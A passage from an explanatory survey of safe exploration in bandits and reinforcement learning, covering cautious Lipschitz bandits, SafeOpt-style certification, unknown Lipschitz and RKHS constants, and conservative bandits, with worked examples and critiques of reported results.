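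The power of T may nevertheless be close to the best possible. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a bound of order T^(2/3)(LK ln T)^(1/3) for K actions and one-dimensional inputs when rewards are between 0 and 1. The power of T is the same, so unbounded losses add only logarithmic factors to the first term. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm in Lipschitz Bandits* (Ozaki and Liu, 2026) studies a related problem in which the agent chooses the point to test instead of receiving it. It proves that with Gaussian noise, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^((n+1)/(n+2)) in n dimensions.

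### Why the bound holds

The proof first bounds the probability that any of the agent's observed averages is far from its bin's true mean. After k commits in a bin, the observed average differs from the true mean by more than γ(k) with probability at most T⁻⁴, which is why γ contains ln(2T⁴). There are at most T possible values of k and at most T² relevant pairs of a bin and a time step, so by Boole's inequality, the probability that any average is off by more than γ(k) is at most T² × T × T⁻⁴, or 1/T.

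The agent decides when to collect data, which could bias the averages. To address this, Liaw and Plaut imagine that the rewards for each bin are written on a tape in advance, and that the agent reads the next one each time it commits in that bin. This gives the same probabilities as the real process because the agent's choice depends on which bin the input is in but not on its position within the bin.

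If some average does mislead the agent, it could make mistakes at every step. Each mistake would add at most about L ln T to the regret, or 1 if the mistake is to abstain. This happens with probability at most 1/T, so over T steps it adds at most about 1 + L ln T to the expected regret, which is 14 for the drone. Without the trusted radius, the regret from each mistake would have no limit, and this step of the proof would fail.

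When the averages are reliable, the remaining regret comes from three places:

- **Clearly harmful bins.** If the mean reward is μ, the number of commits before certification is proportional to at most 1/μ², apart from one extra commit, and each loses at most 2|μ|. The total for the bin is therefore roughly proportional to 1/|μ|. The proof counts a bin as clearly harmful only if |μ| is larger than a multiple of w, so the total is at most of order 1/w, ignoring logarithms. There are about (ln T/w)ⁿ bins.
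- **Bins close to zero.** The agent may never certify these, but each commit there loses at most (3L√n + 1)w. For the drone this is 0.05, or about 25,000 over the run.
- **Inputs outside the region.** Each costs at most 1, which gives the term T·ν̄(ln T).

Reducing the bin width w lowers the loss near zero but creates more bins, each of which the agent has to test separately. Ignoring logarithms, the clearly harmful bins contribute a loss of 1/w^(n+1) and the bins near zero contribute wT. These are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and both are then T^((n+1)/(n+2)).

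### Simulations

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on one-dimensional inputs in runs of up to 500,000 steps, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The inputs came from either a Gaussian distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution with scale 1. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere, meaning the policy generalises perfectly, or 1 − |x|. They ran each algorithm ten times with different random seeds.

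The baselines were a policy that always commits, a policy that always abstains, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that divides the inputs into bins and runs a separate copy of UCB in each. The table gives the exact expected regret of the two fixed policies over 500,000 steps, and its last two columns give the simulation results.

| Inputs | Reward for committing | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Liaw and Plaut's algorithm |
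|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | Performs well | Performs well |
| Cauchy | 1 | 0 | 500,000 | Performs well | Performs well |
| Gaussian | 1 minus distance | 480,000 | 88,000 | Performs well | Performs well |
| Cauchy | 1 minus distance | Infinite | 140,000 | Very high regret | Performs well |

Only the last row shows a benefit from caution. With Gaussian inputs, carelessness does little harm because extreme inputs are rare. With Cauchy inputs, there is a 50% chance that at least one of the 500,000 is more than 459,000 from the origin. Committing on that one input would lose over three times as much as abstaining for the whole run.

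Liaw and Plaut also plotted the agent's behaviour over time for runs with a reward of 1 − |x|. The number of certified bins rose quickly and then levelled off, and the abstention rate stabilised. With Gaussian inputs, almost all abstentions must have come from certified bins, since hardly any inputs were outside the trusted region.

These results are encouraging because the algorithm did well in runs far too short for the bound to guarantee anything. But Liaw and Plaut present them as an illustration and say that rigorous experiments are beyond the scope of the paper. All the inputs were synthetic and one-dimensional, and none of the competing algorithms was designed to be cautious while learning. Liaw and Plaut looked for a risk-sensitive algorithm to include but found none that allowed a fair comparison.

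It would have been useful to also test Lipschitz UCB1 with the same trusted radius. The two algorithms work in much the same way within that radius, so the radius probably accounts for most of the difference in the last row. If so, the main practical lesson is that a standard algorithm needs a limit on how far from familiar inputs it may experiment.

### If L is unknown

The algorithm requires L, σ and T as inputs. If T is unknown, the agent can assume a short run, then double the assumed length and restart the algorithm whenever it reaches the end. Liaw and Plaut leave the case of unknown L and σ to future work.

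When rewards are bounded, an agent can learn without knowing L, though it performs somewhat worse. The method in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) first explores uniformly to get a rough estimate of L. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) gives an algorithm that needs no estimate, but its regret grows with √L instead of L^(1/3), so for L = 64 it is about twice as large. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a related result, that without further assumptions no policy can achieve the best rate for every degree of smoothness unless it knows the degree in advance.

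Not knowing L is more serious when losses are unbounded, and uniform exploration then takes the kind of risk described in the first impossibility theorem. The trusted radius is ln T whatever L is, so if L were 1,000, the agent would still try a commit at the edge of the drone's region, which could lose about 13,000. In the long run, such losses affect only the constant in the regret bound, but the drone's owner may not survive them.

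A designer who knows L could choose the radius from the largest acceptable loss. If that loss is 5 and L = 1, a radius just under 5 is enough. However, keeping the radius fixed as T grows gives up the guarantee of sublinear regret, since the agent would never find out whether the policy works further away. The guarantee requires the agent to tolerate larger losses in longer runs, although these losses grow only as fast as ln T.

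Near some dangers, like the cliff edge, reward changes too abruptly for any reasonable L. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a car that comes within inches of a collision. If the near miss has a reward of 0 and a crash inches away has a reward of −1,000,000, L must be so large that one safe drive is almost no evidence that the next will be safe.

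A better description of the input can sometimes help. Plaut's example is a spot on an X-ray whose cancer risk rises abruptly above 3 mm. If the input is just the spot's size, 3 mm and 3.1 mm look almost the same, but a more suitable encoding would place them far apart. However, someone has to know about the threshold to choose that encoding. The agent doesn't need the encoding if it can detect unfamiliar inputs another way, but Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detection methods measure a suitable kind of distance. In the model, Plaut assumes that the agent can measure its distance from the origin exactly.

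### Changing conditions and traps

Real inputs are rarely independent. If it is windy now, it will probably be windy in a minute. Liaw and Plaut's proof doesn't cover this, but the limit on the loss from a single commit would still hold, because it depends only on the distance from the origin and the Lipschitz constant. If the weather became permanently stormy and every input fell outside the trusted region, the drone would stay safely on the ground but do nothing useful.

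A change in the reward function is more dangerous. Suppose the drone's motor wears out, so that flights in a crosswind of 0.5 begin to fail. The averages still contain thousands of good flights from when the motor was new, so the agent keeps flying until enough bad flights outweigh them.

The model also has no traps. Even after a disastrous flight, the drone gets its next input from the same distribution, as if someone had repaired it. Liaw and Plaut point out that a loss of T in one step is irreparable only for that T, whereas a destroyed drone stays destroyed no matter how long the run lasts. They suggest MDPs with inescapable traps as an alternative model of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues have a guarantee for such MDPs, but it requires a mentor's help.

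### Evidence from neighbouring bins

The algorithm also uses the Lipschitz constant only within each bin, not between bins, so it tests every bin from scratch. An average reward of −5 over 18 flights at a crosswind of 6 is enough to infer that the reward there is below −2.5. With L = 1, the reward must then be negative at every crosswind from about 3.5 to 8.5. That range contains about 400 bins, but the algorithm will still fly in each one until it has certified that bin separately.

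Ozaki and Liu's algorithm shows how an agent could share this evidence. It computes a confidence interval from the observations near a point, then uses the Lipschitz constant to extend the interval's upper limit to the rest of the space. This would probably save the drone many harmful flights, though their lower bound suggests that sharing evidence would not improve the worst-case power of T. To use their method, the agent would also need to know L and σ.

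Good results could be informative too. If the drone could establish that flying in a crosswind of 13 earns at least 0.5, with L = 1 it could safely try 13.5, beyond its original radius. Liaw and Plaut suggest extending the trusted region around bins the agent has certified as positive, but their algorithm doesn't do this.

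## Expanding outward from states known to be safe

Liaw and Plaut's drone flies at least once in every kind of wind it meets inside its trusted region, including harmful kinds. An agent that cannot survive such a trial needs a stricter rule. It can start from states known to be safe and enter a new state only when its measurements show that state is also safe.

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that most later versions build on. One application in the paper is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Some patterns help a patient recover and others cause pain, and nobody knows in advance which ones will help. But similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so a therapist can begin with one the patient tolerates and then try others close to it.

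### What one measurement certifies

As before, g(s) is the safety of state s and h is the safety threshold. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. If the agent knows that g(s) is at least ℓ(s), it can certify every state s′ for which

ℓ(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d(s, s′) is the distance between the two states.

Suppose a rover stands at position 0 on a line, with h = 0 and L = 1 per metre. Its sensor reads 3 and is never wrong by more than 0.5, so g is at least 2.5 there. Since g can fall by at most 1 per metre, every position within 2.5 metres is safe.

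The rover doesn't know the value of g along the rest of the line. To the left, g stays at 3. To the right, it falls by 1 per metre, passing 0 at 3 metres and reaching −2 at 5 metres, then rises at the same rate and is above 0 again after 7 metres. Suppose also that the sensor's readings are exact, although they are guaranteed only to within 0.5. On the left, the rover drives 2.5 metres, reads 3 again and certifies another 2.5 metres, and it can repeat this for as long as the ground stays the same. On the right, it reads 0.5 after 2.5 metres, which gives a lower bound of 0, so it can't certify any further ground.

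If the rover assumes that L is 2, its first measurement certifies only 1.25 metres in each direction. This slows the rover on a continuous line, where it can keep advancing in smaller steps, but can stop it on a grid. If the rover can stop only at whole metres, it moves 1 metre to the right and can go no further, because its lower bound of 1.5 there certifies only another 0.75 metres. If it assumes that L is 3, it cannot leave the start, because its first measurement certifies less than 1 metre in each direction.

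If the rover assumes that L is 0.5, it will certify everything within 5 metres as safe after its first measurement, including the stretch between 3 and 5 metres, where g is below 0. The rover may then drive into that stretch, and no later measurement can undo that.

Even with the correct L, the rover never reaches the safe ground beyond 7 metres, because it would have to certify the unsafe stretch first. Sui and colleagues define how far any algorithm of this kind can get. If measurements can determine g only to within ε, one round of certification extends a safe set S to

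R(S) = S ∪ {s′ : g(s) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s in S}

Repeating this from the safe seed until nothing changes gives the largest set that an algorithm relying on these assumptions can certify as safe. For the rover, with ε = 0.5, this set ends 2.5 metres to the right of the start. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best choice inside the set, so SafeOpt is not penalised if the best choice overall lies on the far side of a gap.

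### Where to measure next

Most sensors have no firm limit on their error, so SafeOpt uses confidence intervals. It computes them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. The designer chooses a kernel, which specifies how strongly the values at two points depend on each other. Given some measurements, the model provides an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for every state, including ones the agent has never visited. The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The interval is

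μ(s) ± √β·σ(s)

where a larger β makes the agent more cautious. At each step, SafeOpt intersects the new interval with all the earlier ones, so the intervals can only shrink.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) uses the two ends of the intervals to define two sets of states. The pessimistic safe set contains the states that are safe judging by the lower ends, and the optimistic safe set contains those that might be safe judging by the upper ends. The agent visits only states in the pessimistic set, and uses the optimistic set to help decide which of them are worth visiting.

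A state is worth measuring if the result could enlarge the pessimistic set, and SafeOpt calls such states expanders. After the rover's first reading on the line, g at 2 metres must lie between 0.5 and 5.5. In the best case, a measurement there would certify everything out to 7.5 metres, so the position is an expander. SafeOpt also keeps a list of states that might have the highest reward, and at each step it measures the expander or listed state with the widest interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never chooses anything below the threshold and, after a finite number of measurements, finds a choice within ε of the best one it could reach.

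### Getting there and getting back

A therapist can switch directly from one stimulation pattern to any other, but a rover has to drive through the places in between. Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, therefore adds two conditions to the safety threshold. The agent must be able to reach a new state in one action from the states it has already accepted, and it must be able to return to them.

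The algorithm checks returnability by working backwards from the accepted states. It adds every certified state from which a single action leads to an accepted state, then repeats this step with the enlarged set until there is nothing left to add.

Suppose a rover can drop from its base into a hollow, and the only way out is a ramp leading back to the base. If the rover has certified both the hollow and the ramp, the check adds the ramp first and then the hollow, so the rover may drop down. If it has certified only the hollow, the check adds nothing and the rover stays at the base, even though the hollow is safe. Unlike in Moldovan and Abbeel's rover example, the result of every move is known here, so the check can require a return path made up entirely of certified states.

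Turchetta and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time to test what each contributes. They simulated a rover on a 120-by-70-metre piece of Martian terrain with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. The rover could enter the crater but not leave it. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin of error. This limit applied only to climbing. Each version ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action.

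| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full algorithm | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action |
| No returnability | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Drove over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| No expanders (measures the most uncertain safe move) | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
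| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The experiment is good evidence that both conditions matter, but it doesn't test the guarantee. The safety theorem requires

β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)

where B limits how irregular g can be, γ is the most that t measurements could reveal about g, and t is the number of the step. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the intervals would extend at least 90 standard deviations to either side at the very first step, and the rover would probably never move. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed β at 2, which by the same formula gives 1.4 standard deviations. They explain that this aims at safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. They also had to tune the kernel to make the rover both safe and willing to explore.

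### When to stop looking for safe states

SafeMDP maps the safe region without considering reward. In Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, the agent first expands the safe region and then looks for reward inside it. In the second phase, it can be optimistic about reward in the usual way, since visiting a state in the certified region that turns out worse than expected only loses it a little reward.

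Building a complete safety map can take a very long time, and much of it may be irrelevant to the task. Wachi and Sui therefore have the agent make a hypothetical plan that is biased towards leaving the certified region. The plan assumes the lowest reward consistent with the evidence for certified states and the highest for states that are only possibly safe, and it lets the agent enter the latter freely. If the best plan still stays inside the certified region, nothing outside can be worth the effort, and the first phase ends. For example, if the rover can get at least 0.8 per step at a certified location, it has no reason to investigate a slope that could offer at most 0.7.

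They prove that the resulting policy is close to the best safe one. A second version of the exercise also accounts for how likely each outside state is to be safe. It stops earlier and works better in practice, but has no such guarantee about reward. Neither version affects safety, because the agent always stays within the pessimistic set.

### Why every state the agent visits is safe

Murali and colleagues' CoLSAFE-MDP (2026) has the same two phases and a short proof of safety. Suppose that every confidence interval is correct, for every state and at every step. This has a probability of at least 1 − δ. The rest of the proof is by induction on the size of the safe set:

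1. The states in the safe seed are safe by assumption.
2. Suppose every state accepted before step t is safe. If the algorithm accepts a new state s at step t, there must be an accepted state s′ with ℓ(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. The intervals are correct, so g(s′) ≥ ℓ(s′). By the Lipschitz condition, g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L·d(s, s′), which is therefore at least h. The new state is safe.
4. The agent moves only between accepted states, so every state it visits is safe.

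To make all the intervals correct with probability at least 1 − δ, Murali and colleagues start with a bound for a single state that holds at all time steps simultaneously. The agent estimates both safety and reward in each state, so they allow each estimate a failure probability of δ/(2|S|), where |S| is the number of states. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any interval is wrong is then at most δ.

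Step 3 fails if the true L is larger than the assumed one.

### A cheaper estimator

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take about eight times as long. CoLSAFE-MDP replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which estimates g at a state by averaging the measurements taken within a distance λ, called the bandwidth.

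For each state, the agent stores the sum of the nearby measurements and their total weight, so it doesn't need to recompute these averages from scratch. A new measurement changes the stored numbers only for states within λ of it, so the time an update takes doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

Measurements from neighbouring states introduce an error of their own, because g may differ there by up to Lλ. If all nearby measurements have equal weight, N of them give an interval that extends

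Lλ + (σ/N)·√(2(1 + N)·ln(2|S|√(1 + N)/δ))

to either side, where σ describes the size of the sensor noise. Murali and colleagues use L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. On a grid of 1,600 cells, the distance is 0.35 after one measurement, 0.15 after ten and 0.10 after 100. It never falls below 0.08, however much data the agent collects.

This makes expansion quick on gentle ground and slow near the safety limit, which is −0.55 for the Mars rover. On flat ground, where g is 0, the rover can certify everything within about 2.5 cells as safe from a single accurate measurement. On a 20-degree slope, it needs about 47 measurements in or near the same cell before it can certify even an adjacent cell.

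The error that never disappears also limits the guarantee about reward. Exploration ends when every interval in the certified region extends at most β̄ to either side, where the designer chooses a β̄ above Lλ. From then on, the value of the agent's policy is within

2β̄/(1 − γ)

of the best safe policy's, where γ is now the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and β̄ just above 0.08, this is about 16. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so the agent might fall short by 16% of the maximum. The proof also works only for a best policy that stays inside the certified region, so a rich area that the agent could have certified but didn't would not count against it.

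Exploration is certain to end within D|S|N steps, where D is the longest trip between two certified states and N is the number of measurements each state needs. For β̄ = 0.1 on the same grid, N is 109, so if the longest trip is 78 steps, the bound is about 13.6 million steps. Murali and colleagues expect real runs to be much shorter because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring cells.

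### The Mars comparison

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP on terrain data from around a Martian crater. CoLSAFE-MDP explored in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP. CoLSAFE-MDP had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one during exploration. In the reward phase, CoLSAFE-MDP's average reward was 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP.

They also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times SNO-MDP's 674. This cannot be right as described, because a 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, and about a sixth of them are unsafe. Certifying all of the roughly 1,330 safe cells would give only about twice SNO-MDP's total. CoLSAFE-MDP's higher reward suggests that it did find more useful states, but the size of the advantage is unclear.

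The saving in computing time is more convincing, since it follows from how the two estimators work. But CoLSAFE-MDP needs more measurements than SNO-MDP, and a rover may have to drive to take each one. CoLSAFE-MDP therefore suits a robot that has a slow processor but can move easily, and is less attractive when power for driving is scarce.

The violation counts are weak evidence for or against either guarantee. SNO-MDP ran with a fixed β of 4.1 instead of the value its theorem requires, so its one violation doesn't contradict the theorem. For CoLSAFE-MDP, Murali and colleagues reused the L of 0.08 from their randomly generated test grids and don't report checking it against the Martian terrain. That value implies that flat ground is at least seven cells away from any slope that is too steep, which is a strong assumption for a crater.

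### Practising on something similar

SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and CoLSAFE-MDP all assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) instead considers actions with random results, whose probabilities the agent has to learn.

Their example is Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. He couldn't learn by falling off that rope, but he could practise on a similar one a few feet above the ground. If a step has the same effect on both ropes, whatever he learns on the low one also applies to the high one.

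The designer gives the agent two things. One is a mapping, α, that pairs each possible outcome of an action with the equivalent outcome of a similar action elsewhere, such as "half a metre further along the high rope" with "half a metre further along the low rope". The other is a limit, Δ, on how much the probabilities of paired outcomes can differ:

Σₛ′ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and s̃ and ã are the practice state and action. If the ropes behave identically, Δ is 0.

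The agent also needs to know that some outcomes are impossible, which trials alone cannot prove. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, and that the agent knows τ. If τ is 0.1, a possible outcome has at most about a 0.003% chance of not appearing in 100 trials. They also require Δ to be at most τ/4 for any analogy the agent relies on. An outcome that is impossible on the low rope then has a probability of at most τ/4 on the high one. This is below τ, so the outcome must be impossible there too.

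At each point, the agent finds the best plan under optimistic assumptions. If it has already certified everything the plan might involve, it carries the plan out. Otherwise it identifies the uncertified actions the plan needs, looks for safe actions similar to them or to the steps on the way back, and practises those. It doesn't explore parts of the safe region that are irrelevant to the plan.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long the run, and the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is limited. Random outcomes don't add risk at each step, because the agent accepts an action only if every possible result leaves it with a safe way to continue and eventually get back. The safety guarantee can fail only if the agent's estimates are wrong. The method therefore cannot handle a small risk that never goes away.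 If every move a rover makes has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking an axle for good, no move is safe by this definition, and there is no safe seed to start from. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition can accommodate such a rover.

Roderick and colleagues tested the method on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous squares and on a simple platform game. Their agent never reached an unsafe state, and neither did the restricted versions of standard algorithms that they built for comparison. Unrestricted algorithms reached many unsafe states, even though they could use the same analogies to learn faster.

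| Unrestricted algorithm | Average unsafe states reached, islands | Average unsafe states reached, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based interval estimation, which explores optimistically towards the goal | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random | 915 | 768 |

The safe agent also wasted far fewer steps than the other safe versions. The main difficulty is finding good analogies. The agent takes α and Δ as given and cannot check them on the high rope without stepping onto it. For example, a designer who sets Δ to 0 because the two ropes are the same steel may have overlooked the wind between the towers.

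### The constants nobody knows

The same difficulty affects the whole family of methods and is the main objection to them. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that the safety of SafeOpt and the methods derived from it depends on B, the limit on irregularity in Turchetta and colleagues' formula, and that nobody knows how to obtain B. It is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions that the kernel defines. Functions that vary more sharply have larger norms, and the confidence intervals are valid only if B is at least as large as the true norm.

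Fiedler and colleagues review the known ways of expressing this norm and find none that would let an engineer derive a figure from realistic knowledge of a robot or a patient. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants instead uses a rule of thumb, such as setting the width of the intervals to two, three or four standard deviations. The width can't be tuned by trial and error, because the trials would already have to be safe.

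To measure the consequences, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with an allowed failure probability of 1%. The last column of the table shows how far the final choice's value was above the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible margin. LoSBO is their own alternative.

| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
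|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, two standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average rate of violations is below the permitted 1%, but the rate on the worst function is 13 times that limit. The average is misleading because the guarantee should hold for every function that satisfies the assumptions, and a hospital with one patient has only one function. Choosing a very large B for safety isn't a good solution either, because at twice the correct value, two thirds of the runs never got started.

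Fiedler and colleagues respond by removing B from the safety rule. LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, uses the rule from the rover on the line. It takes a reading, subtracts the largest possible sensor error and L times the distance to another point, and certifies that point if the result is still above the threshold. The Gaussian process only helps choose where to measure next, so a badly chosen kernel can slow the agent down but can't make it unsafe. If L and the bound on sensor error are correct, no violation can happen, so the guarantee doesn't need a δ. However, there is no proof that LoSBO explores well. CoLSAFE-MDP also needs no B, but it keeps a δ because it allows for unbounded noise.

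L is easier to discuss than B because it has a physical meaning. An engineer may be able to say how much a motor's temperature can rise when the current increases by one amp. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations, which seems the better approach where the physics is well understood. But for LoSBO's perfect record in the table, Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the function itself and added 10%. The experiment shows what the algorithm does when L is known, and a user who guesses too low has no protection. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating L from data doesn't solve this, because collecting the data already requires safe measurements.

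Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep B but estimate it during exploration. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that match the measurements so far, apart from noise, and computes the norm of each. It discards the largest few per cent and uses the largest remaining norm as B, unless a neural network's estimate or an earlier value of B is higher. With few measurements, the random functions differ widely and B is large. As measurements accumulate, the random functions come to resemble the true function and the estimate tightens.

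On 200 generated functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, though its settings allowed for about 20 such errors. On six simulated control tasks, it improved the starting policy every time without violating the safety limit. SafeOpt with a low B often violated the limit, for instance by crashing a lunar lander, and with a high B it mostly explored very little or stopped early. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm in 30 experiments, all of them safe.

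The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. With the settings used in the experiments, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and there is up to a 1% chance that the guarantee itself fails. It also assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to having access to nature's distribution, which nobody has, and that their random functions act as a prior. Replacing an unknown number with an unknown distribution is an improvement if the distribution is broad enough to include the real function, but the measurements alone cannot establish that it is.

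An example from Tokmak and colleagues shows why the edge of the safe region is the hardest place to judge. Suppose a controller multiplies a robot's distance from its target by a at every step. With a = 0.9999, an initial error of 1 metre shrinks to less than a tenth of a millimetre after 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22 kilometres. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be least smooth in unsafe areas, so they also estimate B separately within small regions around past measurements, which lets the agent explore faster where the function is smooth. But an agent that has only tried values of a well below 1 has seen a smooth function, and its data contain little evidence of how abruptly that changes.

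## Exploring with a safe policy to fall back on

SafeOpt and its successors certify that a state is safe before the agent enters it. An agent that already has a complete safe policy can sometimes skip this step. If the policy does better than the safety limit requires, the agent can use that margin for experiments that may go badly.

### How much exploration the slack allows

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of ten steps, and each step on which it bumps into something costs 1, so a trip costs at most 10. The limit is an expected cost of 5 per trip. The robot has a fallback policy with an expected cost of 2, which leaves a slack of 3.

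Before each trip, the robot picks an untested policy with probability p and the fallback policy otherwise. It knows nothing about the untested policy, so it assumes a cost of 10. The expected cost of the trip is then at most 10p + 2(1 − p), which stays within the limit as long as p is at most 3/8, or 0.375. For a limit d, a fallback cost b and a worst possible cost w, the condition is

p ≤ (d − b)/(w − b)

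| Fallback cost | Worst possible cost | Largest exploration probability (limit of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.375 |
| 4.9 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 2 | No upper limit | 0 |

The limit applies to the average cost over the random choice of policy. An exploratory trip can still have a cost of 10, twice the limit, and at p = 0.375 there is a 99% chance of at least one such trip in the first ten.

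That may be fine for bumps, but it doesn't work for catastrophes. Suppose the only harm that counts is the robot falling down the stairs and being destroyed, and its owner accepts a 5% risk of this over 1,000 trips. Spread evenly, that allows a risk of 0.005% per trip. If an untested policy might be certain to destroy the robot, the robot can explore with a probability of only 0.005% per trip, even if it never falls under the fallback policy. That is an average of 0.05 exploratory trips in the whole run. However the risk is spread, the chance of ever trying such a policy can't be higher than the total risk the owner accepts. So slack is useful when the robot can tolerate the harm, or when it has evidence that the untested policy is less dangerous than the worst case.

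The robot also needs an accurate estimate of its slack. If the fallback policy actually costs 4 instead of 2, exploring with probability 0.375 gives an expected cost of up to 6.25. A small slack takes more trips to verify than a large one. If the cost of a trip has a standard deviation of 2, measuring the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 1,600 trips.

### Conservative bandits

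A business can often tolerate a bad day as long as its total income holds up. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. Their agent has a default action with average reward μ₀ and K alternatives. It must satisfy

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t for every t

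where μ(s) is the average reward of the action it chose at step s, and α is the fraction it may lose, here 0.1.

The agent's margin is the left side minus the right side. If μ₀ is 0.5, the agent has to earn 0.45 per step, so each use of the default action adds 0.05 to the margin. An untested action might earn nothing, which would reduce the margin by 0.45. The agent therefore has to take the default action nine times before it can try an untested one.

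The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the action that ordinary UCB would choose. It then calculates what the margin would be after taking that action, using the lower confidence limit for every alternative it has tried. If the margin would be at least zero, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default. At first, the agent counts almost no reward from an experiment. As the confidence intervals shrink, it counts more reward from its earlier experiments, which restores part of the margin. Once an action's lower limit is above 0.45, taking it adds to the margin.

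Wu and colleagues compare this with a simpler method that saves up enough margin for the whole run and then switches to ordinary UCB. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret of the two methods over T steps grows as follows:

| Method | Regret | With K = 4, α = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5 and T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| UCB with no condition | √(KT) | 200 |
| Save first, then explore | √(KT)/(αμ₀) | 4,000 |
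| Conservative UCB | √(KT) + K/(αμ₀) | 280 |

The extra regret from Conservative UCB's caution hardly grows with the length of the run. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this extra regret in the worst case, even one that has to satisfy the condition only at the last step. If the agent has to learn μ₀ as well, the regret is of the same order. In simulations with a default reward of 0.5, one better alternative and three worse ones, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB.

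The condition holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, but it concerns average rewards, so actual revenue can still fall below the limit by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the condition to the rewards the agent actually receives.

A saved margin also allows long runs of poor results. After 900 default steps, an agent could take 100 steps in a row with no reward. A company with cash in reserve might survive that, but a patient might not survive 100 useless doses, even after 900 good ones. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter condition that requires each round's reward to reach the required fraction of the baseline's, so the agent can't build up a margin.

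Keeping track of the margin is harder in an MDP. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the reward a baseline policy collects in t steps may differ considerably from t times its long-run average. Exploration can also leave the agent in a worse state than the baseline would have reached, and switching back to the baseline doesn't immediately undo that.

### Zero violation in constrained MDPs

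Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities, rewards and costs but already knows one policy that satisfies the cost limit with slack. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost.

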